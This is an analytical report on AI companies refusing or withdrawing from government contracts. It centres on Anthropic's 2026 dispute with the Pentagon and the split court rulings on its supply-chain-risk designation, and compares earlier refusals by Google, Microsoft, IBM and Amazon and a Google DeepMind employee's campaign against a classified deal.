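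Anthropic's rejection of the terms meets the four conditions for an exercised refusal. The Pentagon made an identifiable request, first in the negotiations and then in Hegseth's ultimatum. Amodei, who had the power to answer for the company, said no on 26 February, and nobody above him is known to have reversed his answer.

The Pentagon did not obtain Claude for "all lawful uses", and it began to replace the model on its classified networks. The government could dispute who caused this, because Michael was still negotiating when Hegseth ended the relationship. But the appeals court that later upheld one of the designations found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The finding is especially strong evidence of cause because the judges ruled against the company.

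### What the refusal cost

Trump's order of 27 February applied to the whole federal government, including agencies with no military role. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase out Claude, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a manufacturer of army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The government later conceded in court that he had no legal authority for the ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic.

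Agencies obeyed within hours. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department officials were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency responsible for nuclear weapons sent the company stop-work orders. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model.

Michael finished the written justification, a four-page memo, on 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, even though he was still negotiating the contract with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government dropped this claim during the lawsuit, after Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot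 access the models once the Pentagon has installed them.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement of the designation would cost it between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

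These are the company's own forecasts, and the courts blocked most of the measures before anyone could test the forecasts. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Still, Anthropic evidently survived its refusal, since it raised a record sum from investors in November. A smaller supplier that depended on defence work might not have survived.

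Other parts of the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible uses of Mythos, the company's new model. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. According to Mongan, most agencies were still working with Anthropic by late July, and two had paused their contracts.

### Two designations in two courts

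Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at about the same time, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The laws were a 2010 provision on national security computer systems, usually called section 3252, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing Lin's decisions. Any appeal from her court goes to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco.

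| | Section 3252 | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Includes "manipulating" a product to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Request to suspend it denied, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

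Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

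Less than two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which left Anthropic protected against only one of the two. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

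### The August ruling and its limits

Lin's final ruling in August rested mainly on the First Amendment, which prohibits the government from punishing people for speaking on public matters. She concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth's announcement had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". Michael's memo listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons for regarding it as a threat. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, although Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years.

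She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252. She reasoned that Congress had written that law against hidden sabotage, which is quite different from openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to show that he seriously considered a milder measure.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

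More importantly, her ruling gives suppliers no right to keep a customer. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The Pentagon can therefore stop doing business with a company that refuses its terms, but the government may not go on to ruin that company for publicly explaining why it refused. Harlow had already told her that the Pentagon expected to finish removing Claude by 30 September.

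### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted whether a court could second-guess Hegseth. The third, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026).

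Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. They held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. They accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had pointed out that it cannot turn Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company decides how each new version behaves, and that the Pentagon cannot make do with systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely without first examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

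Henderson, dissenting, read the same law more narrowly. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought "manipulate" meant intentional deception and could not apply to a company that enforces its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

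The two laws use different words, so the courts did not directly contradict each other on the definitions. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

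This disagreement matters to any company that is considering a refusal. On Lin's account, a supplier that refused the Pentagon privately might have lost only a contract, but on the D.C. Circuit's, keeping quiet would not have protected it, because the refusal was the reason for the exclusion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the ruling as "troubling" because it leaves contractors unsure what conduct could make them a supply chain risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning. Every AI company trains its models to decline some requests, and the majority's definition has no obvious exception for this.

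Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

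The California litigation may not be over either. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if Anthropic won completely in California, the designation under the 2018 law would remain in force, and the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

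## Reported cases: other refusals from 2018 to 2026

Outsiders know about refusals other than Anthropic's only from news reports, leaked records and the companies' statements. These sources usually show what a government wanted and what the company said in public, but seldom who inside the company made the decision.

### Google and Project Maven

By April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to scrap the company's contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, according to Fortune (2018). Google said the work was for "non-offensive" purposes. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no similar work until they were ready. She also apologised for signing the contract without such principles in place.

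Her promise did not affect the existing contract. The protest grew to about 4,000 signatures and several people resigned. In early June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

This decision meets all four conditions for an exercised refusal. The Pentagon was using Google's technology for a known purpose, Greene ran the business that held the contract, she said no, and the contract lapsed. Pichai may have made the decision himself and left Greene to announce it, but either had the power to refuse.

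It was also a mild refusal, since Google kept analysing drone footage for months after Greene's announcement. Palantir then took over the work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* reports that Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

In October 2018 Google declined to bid for another Pentagon contract, JEDI, a cloud computing project worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI Principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, which could have kept it out even if nobody had objected to the work. Google did not say who had decided.

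Google's reluctance had ended by December 2022, when the company won a share of the $9 billion contract that succeeded JEDI, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

### Facial recognition for the police

In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference at Stanford University that the company had turned down a California police agency. According to Reuters, the agency wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to check the face of everyone they stopped against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that the software would wrongly flag women and members of minorities more often than white men, because its training pictures were mostly of white men. Police would then have held more innocent people from those groups for questioning.

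Smith described the request in detail but did not name the agency, so nobody outside the company could ask the agency what had happened. He also said "we" had refused, without identifying a person or committee. The refusal most likely came from the company's Sensitive Uses reviewers, who had started work in 2017.

Their handling of another product suggests that they could at least delay a sale. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report carried by Euronews, says that they debated software that can copy a person's voice for more than two years. They consulted Smith, then approved its release with restrictions. If they handled the police request the same way, the refusal may have been their decision, Smith's or a joint one.

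The next refusals came in a single week in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each withheld facial recognition from the police because of concerns about racial profiling (Meyer and Murray, 2020, *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem*).

IBM went furthest when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. Krishna clearly had the power to make the decision, but the withdrawal fails the first condition because it applied to every customer and he did not mention a request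 from any government.

IBM's AI ethics board, made up of about 20 department leaders, turned down a client early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The client wanted facial recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would be sufficient and would intrude less on privacy. IBM did not reveal whether the client was a government.

IBM's 2020 commitment to stop offering facial recognition was limited to "general-purpose" software. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would include facial recognition for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system was consistent with that commitment because the Home Office would not use it for mass surveillance.

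Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, and later extended it indefinitely. Unlike IBM's withdrawal, the pause affected a known government use. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had been using Rekognition to identify suspects and stopped after the announcement. Amazon's statement was unsigned, and the company did not say who made the decision.

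Amazon's pause was also narrower than it sounded. In January 2024, FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the pause applied only to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that nothing suggested the FBI was violating it.

Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until Congress regulated it. Brad Smith, the company's president, said it had no such sales at the time, so the promise did not cut off any existing customer.

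### Refusals of other governments

Microsoft's most consequential refusal concerned Israel. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The journalists' sources said intelligence officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes.

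Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and announced in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the August article, it opened another review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records and messages but not the data that the Israeli military had stored.

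On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited the company's long-standing ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians and thanked the Guardian for reporting information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

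The Guardian's article was the immediate trigger for the cut-off, but staff had been pressing Microsoft for more than a year. Members of the group No Azure for Apartheid had interrupted company events, and in August 2025 protesters occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired several of them. The campaign had not led to a cut-off before the article appeared, but it may have made the company respond to the article faster.

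The cut-off meets all four conditions. The journalists identified the user and the use, Smith announced the decision as the company's president, Microsoft disabled the services, and nobody above Smith reversed it. However, the cut-off had limited practical effect. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to serve other parts of the Israeli military.

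Other refusals outside the United States are harder to assess:

- In the 2019 talk about the California police, Smith also said that Microsoft had declined to put facial recognition on cameras across a foreign capital. He did not name the country, but said that Freedom House, which rates political rights around the world, had classed it as not free.
- In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for software that would track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so it was removing unauthorised users and gave up no contract.
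- In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, had sold its majority stake in a surveillance venture in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. The buyer was SenseTime's partner in the business, which could carry on without it. SenseTime did not present the sale as a refusal.

### Anthropic and federal law enforcement

In September 2025 Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused requests from contractors working for US federal law enforcement agencies. The contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of Americans, which Anthropic's usage policy forbids. Semafor's sources were two senior White House officials, who complained that Anthropic was applying its rules selectively for political reasons.

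The refusal fits Anthropic's published position at the time, which allowed governments no exception for domestic surveillance. The officials had no obvious reason to invent the refusal, since it made their own suppliers look obstructed. But they were anonymous critics of the company and may have left out details that would make it look more reasonable.

In the SiliconANGLE commentary *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025), Emre Kazim of the AI governance company Holistic AI treats the refusal as a new kind of red line. He argues that earlier privacy disputes mostly concerned how companies collected data and whether people had consented, whereas Anthropic was objecting to how easily a language model can search data that an agency already holds and draw inferences from it.

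Three of the four conditions remain uncertain because the report does not make clear exactly what the contractors asked for, who at Anthropic answered them, or whether they did the same work with another company's model. The person who answered may have been a junior employee applying a clear rule, which would have required no special authority. Someone more senior would probably have had to approve an exception. If a junior employee was just applying the rule, the refusal depended more on the written ban than on any individual's power to refuse.

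### Google and the drone swarm contest

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, and was among the companies selected. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, it told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) made the withdrawal public on 28 April. Google's official reason was "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg indicated that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

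The contest was for software that would let a commander turn a whole drone swarm by saying "left". Special Operations Command and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, ran it together over six months. According to the Bloomberg story reprinted in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, the later stages included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* quotes the Pentagon as saying the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems.

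A reviewer would therefore have had little doubt that this was weapons work. But Google had dropped its pledge against weapons a year earlier, and people could disagree about whether its remaining principles allow a system in which a human commander gives the orders.

A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that after reviewing the project, the company "decided not to pursue a bid" to concentrate on work where its models were most effective. This description is odd because Google had already submitted a proposal and won a place. The spokesperson also said the company assesses hundreds of government opportunities a year and favours those that suit its resources and technical strengths, but did not respond to questions about the ethics review.

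Both reasons could be true. A manager who was short of engineers might have welcomed an ethical objection to a difficult project, or a reviewer's objection might have persuaded the manager that the engineers would be more useful elsewhere. But if resources were the only reason, it is hard to see why the records would connect the withdrawal to an ethics review.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was already public, so Google had a motive to play down any ethical objection. The word "resourcing" implied no criticism of the customer.

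Staff protest probably did not prompt Google's withdrawal from the contest. Hundreds of its AI researchers signed an open letter, but they sent it in late April, more than ten weeks after the withdrawal, although SlashGear implies that the letter came first. It is not clear how many employees knew that Google had entered, and the records show that several people who had worked on the project were disappointed to leave it.

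Their disappointment suggests that the decision came from outside the project team, and that whoever made it could overrule people who wanted to continue. It does not show whether the ethics reviewers made the decision or an executive did after reading their advice. The Next Web writes that the review "could not approve" the project, but Bloomberg's account does not go that far.

### Who could stop a project at Google

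Google has not named the people who reviewed the drone project. The best evidence of what they could do comes from Google's cloud business, which had two ethics committees by 2020. *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) explains that Iced Tea reviewed products intended for many customers, while Lemonaid reviewed systems that individual customers wanted Google to build for them. The drone project would have gone to Lemonaid if Google still divided the work this way.

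Tracy Frey, who sat on both committees, wrote in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020) that their members came from across Google and ranged from early-career staff to senior executives. Several had backgrounds in ethics, philosophy or social science. They reviewed custom projects "well before they are signed", when stopping a deal would cost less and would not mean breaking a contract.

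Google's Lemonaid committee, a group of about 20 managers, engineers and social scientists, could block a deal. In September 2020 a financial company asked Google to build a system to help it decide whom to lend money to. Google expected such work to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But the committee feared that the system would learn from past discrimination. In October it voted unanimously against the project, and Google turned the client down. According to Euronews, the committee then barred all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

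The committee closed a whole market to the sales team, so its role must have been more than advisory. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated summary, says reviewers there also have the power to decide whether to pursue an application. If the decision might affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it instead. In 2020 that council of more than a dozen members held back new services for reading emotions from people's faces.

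None of these examples involved a government. The lending project would have been easier to refuse than a military one, because the client was a single company with no power to punish Google. A Pentagon project might also affect Google's other business with the government, so it could matter to executives who had never heard of Lemonaid.

The reviewers may also have lost influence before 2026. In early 2024 Google restructured its Responsible Innovation team. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* calls the team Google's primary internal watchdog for AI ethics. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left her post, and about 90 per cent of the staff moved to a trust and safety department, according to BTW Media. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form.

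Two years later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) described several review bodies. A forum at DeepMind approves the release of new models, and other forums and expert reviewers examine new applications before launch. A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors makes recommendations about the long-term risks of very advanced AI. None of these bodies clearly covers the drone project, which was an entry in a Pentagon contest rather than a product launch or a long-term question.

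Google had some kind of review for sensitive customers. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, told employees at a staff meeting in January 2026 that the company had a "robust process" for reviewing uses, according to Telecom Live's *Google sent 'clear message' to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. He also said Google was "leaning more" into national security work, TechSpot reported. The withdrawal came within weeks of that meeting, which suggests that the review could lead to a refusal even when the leadership wanted more defence business.

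The review apparently did not prevent the classified agreement in April, which lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to existing models does not amount to building special ones for it. The Next Web doubts that the distinction matters much on a classified network, where the Pentagon could use the general model for the same military tasks.

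Reviewers considering a proposal to control drones by voice can ask what the drones will do and vote on the answer, but a licence for any lawful purpose gives them no particular use to examine. A company could therefore refuse a weapons project and soon afterwards sell the Pentagon a model that could help with a similar one, without anyone reversing the earlier decision.

OpenAI, Palantir and xAI won places in the contest. Anthropic, the company best known for its red lines, applied but was not chosen. It had decided that its proposal was compatible with its ban on fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that it applied during its difficult negotiations with the Pentagon. The company that pulled out had earlier dropped its weapons pledge, so published rules were a poor guide to what either company would do.

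Google's withdrawal meets three of the four conditions for an exercised refusal. The Pentagon had a specific project, Google said no, and the contest went ahead without its technology. The fourth condition, an identified decision-maker, is missing. Minutes of the ethics review, or the stop message sent to the project team, would probably be enough to identify one.

### The cases compared

The table shows which of the four conditions each main case met. It leaves out Anthropic's 2026 refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which met all four conditions, and cases where too little is known to judge.

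| Case | Main trigger | Government request or use | Decider | No given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Staff protest | Known | Greene, perhaps with Pichai | Yes | Contract lapsed |
| Google, JEDI, 2018 | AI Principles and missing certifications | Known | Not named | Yes | No bid, but the cause is mixed |
| Microsoft, California police, 2019 | Internal assessment | Described, but agency not named | Not named | Yes, according to Smith | No sale, according to Smith |
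| IBM, facial recognition, 2020 | Public protest | None identified | Krishna | Only a general withdrawal | Product withdrawn |
| Amazon, Rekognition, 2020 | Public protest | Known | Not named | Yes | At least one police agency stopped using it |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2025 | Press investigation | Known | Smith | Yes | Some services disabled |
| Anthropic, law enforcement, 2025 | Usage policy | Known only in outline | Not named | Yes, according to officials | No exception, according to officials |
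| OpenAI, China-linked accounts, 2025 | OpenAI's own monitoring | Link to government suspected | Not named | Yes | Accounts closed |
| Google, drone swarm, 2026 | Internal ethics review | Known | Not named | Yes | Google left the contest |

Only Maven and Microsoft's cut-off in Israel clearly meet all four conditions. Staff protest caused one of them and a press investigation the other.

Companies' own reviews, rules or monitoring were the most common trigger, accounting for four of the nine cases, or five if Google's decision on JEDI is included. Public protest triggered two, and staff protest and press exposure one each. The categories overlap, since Google wrote the principles it cited over JEDI in response to the Maven protest, and Microsoft's employees had campaigned against its work in Israel long before the Guardian's article.

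The person who decided is named in three of the four refusals that followed outside pressure or staff protest, but in none of those that began inside a company. This is probably because a company under public pressure needs a senior person to announce its answer. An internal review has no public audience, and its members may prefer to stay anonymous. The cases therefore show more about which executives speak for a company than about which reviewers can stop a deal.

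The count also misses refusals that nobody reported. The drone withdrawal stayed secret for more than ten weeks and became public only because someone showed Bloomberg the records. If Google's reviewers had rejected other government projects on ethical grounds, the public might never have heard of them. Internal refusals are probably more common than the table suggests, but there is no way to estimate by how much.

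Companies also choose which refusals to publicise. When Smith described the California case in 2019, he was campaigning for laws on facial recognition, and the story made Microsoft look like a responsible supplier. In the same talk he said the company had agreed to provide the technology to an American prison. IBM's withdrawal won praise, although CNBC reported at the time that the business had brought in little revenue.

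## Insider accounts: staff who tried to stop a government deal

The people who reviewed Google's drone project have not described their work publicly, but employees who unsuccessfully asked for a refusal have been more open. Their accounts show whom they thought they had to persuade and who answered them, which gives some idea of who could have refused.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind with no authority over contracts, tried for about two months to stop Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, and left after the company signed it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his efforts almost day by day.

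Turner's campaign began with a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026 its officers shot dead at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the department. On 9 February he asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its work on Gemini, how he could help to end those sales. Dean suggested that he email Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive; Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind; and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. Turner wrote to all three and got no reply.

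Dean may just have been passing on an awkward request. But if he meant the advice seriously, then Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, thought the decision belonged to those three executives. He did not direct Turner to an ethics committee.

At the end of February, when Anthropic was facing Hegseth's ultimatum and reporters were writing that Google was close to its own deal, Turner shifted his attention to the Pentagon. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop an agreement that crossed Anthropic's red lines. Turner also looked for help outside the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, told a conference in Paris that his association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic, but it never held the poll.

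In March Dean signed an amicus brief, a court filing by outsiders to a lawsuit, in support of Anthropic. Turner urged Google's lawyers to file one on Google's behalf. They did not, though Microsoft did.

Senior managers kept telling Turner that month that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He didn't believe them and circulated a memo arguing that Google would probably give in, because it had complied with the government in easier cases, held many government contracts and faced antitrust litigation. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of the managers.

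Turner also used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal with contract language and a plan for an internal review body. At lunch on 17 March he suggested that Dean lead this body, and Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, this is what followed:

1. Neither of them answered his first message.
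2. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior staff.
3. About a week later he spoke to the junior staff, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that he would not hear back for months.
4. He returned to the two senior people, and one asked him to come back with updates as the situation developed.
5. He pointed out that the Pentagon wanted its new terms in every contract by July, and asked them to decide either way whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again. Neither replied.

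Google signed the government contract on 27 April, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 that night. The contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were not binding, and he felt unable to keep working at Google. He left on 9 June.

Turner says nobody at Google ever told him no. The policy staff could stop his proposal by not answering it, and the contract would go ahead unless someone acted to stop it. Turner could not force anyone to make a decision.

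### How much of Turner's account outsiders can check

Turner does not quote private conversations without permission. He warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of them and should "weight them accordingly".

| Part of the account | Outside support | Rests on Turner's word |
|---|---|---|
| Petition to Dean | The New York Times reported it and quoted from it | How he gathered the signatures |
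| Dean's support for Anthropic | Dean signed a public court filing | That Turner asked him to sign |
| Managers' assurances | None | What they told him, and how senior they were |
| The 25-page proposal | Turner has published a general version | Experts' praise, Hassabis's reply and the policy staff's silence |
| Secrecy about the deal | An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Fortune much the same | How he learned of the signing |
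| Terms of the deal | The Information reported them | Nothing important |

The managers' assurances matter most for the question of authority, but they have the least support. If Turner reports them accurately, the managers either did not know what Google's leaders would accept or knew and misled him. Or they may have been describing Google's negotiating position in good faith, before the company accepted weaker terms. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that, according to employees organising against the deal, Google had proposed contract language to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. In any of these cases, the managers apparently did not make the final decision.

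Some of Turner's summaries are stronger than his own details support. In the shorter version of his story, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he writes that senior staff "never got back to me" after the junior staff's review. In the longer version, he writes that a senior person did respond and asked for updates, and he concedes that he does not know why the evaluation stalled and that there could have been a legitimate reason.

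Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. His view of Dean depends on a guess that Dean never made the threat, which he infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract. This inference is weak, because Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Even if Turner is right about Dean's importance to the company, that gave Dean influence over Pichai's decision but no recognised power to block the contract himself.

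### The April letter and management's reply

On Monday 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject all classified military work. They argued that Google could not see what the Pentagon did with a model on a classified network. The Next Web reports that a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line.

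The letter came too late to have much effect. Google and the Pentagon signed at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Pichai probably had a few hours at most to consider the request, after months of negotiation. It looked as though he had taken a day because most people learned of the deal on Tuesday.

Google defended the deal on the Tuesday. The company said in a public statement that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued in a memo to staff that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (Financial Times, quoted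 in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*).

Walker makes a serious argument for working with governments in general, since a company that refuses all military work gives up its chance to influence how armed forces use AI. But the employees objected more specifically to work that Google could not monitor. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that the memo did not directly confirm that the contract existed.

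The employees wrote to Pichai, and a member of his senior team answered them. The organisers also complained that Pichai had approved the earlier rollout of Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel without discussing usage limits with staff. Both fit the view that he had the final say as chief executive. It is still not public who approved the April contract, or whether any review committee examined it.

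### Dean, Hassabis and the 2018 pledge

Turner appealed to Dean and Hassabis partly because both had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge described these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 5,000 people signed it, including DeepMind's other co-founders, and DeepMind signed as an organisation.

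The pledge gave no one the power to refuse a contract. It also did not cover Google's 2026 sale of a general-purpose model under terms that discouraged, but did not prohibit, its use in autonomous weapons. A signatory could reasonably argue that this sale is not support for such weapons. Turner replies that the Pentagon wants them, and that Google's choice not to know how its model is used "does not absolve responsibility". He thinks signatories who stayed should have explained how the deal was compatible with the pledge, said openly that they no longer held to it, or resigned.

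Dean publicly opposed some of the uses. He wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. He also signed the brief for Anthropic, which set him apart from Google's other executives. What he said to Pichai about Google's own contract is unknown.

In August 2026 Dean left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company in which Google will invest. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that Dean told the New York Times he wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. He did not cite the Pentagon deal, and nothing public shows that it was the reason he left.

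Hassabis has changed his position more openly. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2025 he co-wrote the announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI Principles. When an interviewer later asked whether he had compromised, he said no. He argued that DeepMind had to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He also said "nothing's changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

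The last claim is hard to accept. A company that drops a list of forbidden uses and keeps a general test has changed its principles, even if it has good reasons. The rest of Hassabis's case is stronger. He told his biographer that people who write strict rules years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places, and that a board set up to oversee safety would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 gives him some support. He concluded that he could do more good by earning the trust of Google's leaders and taking part in discussions when safety questions came up.

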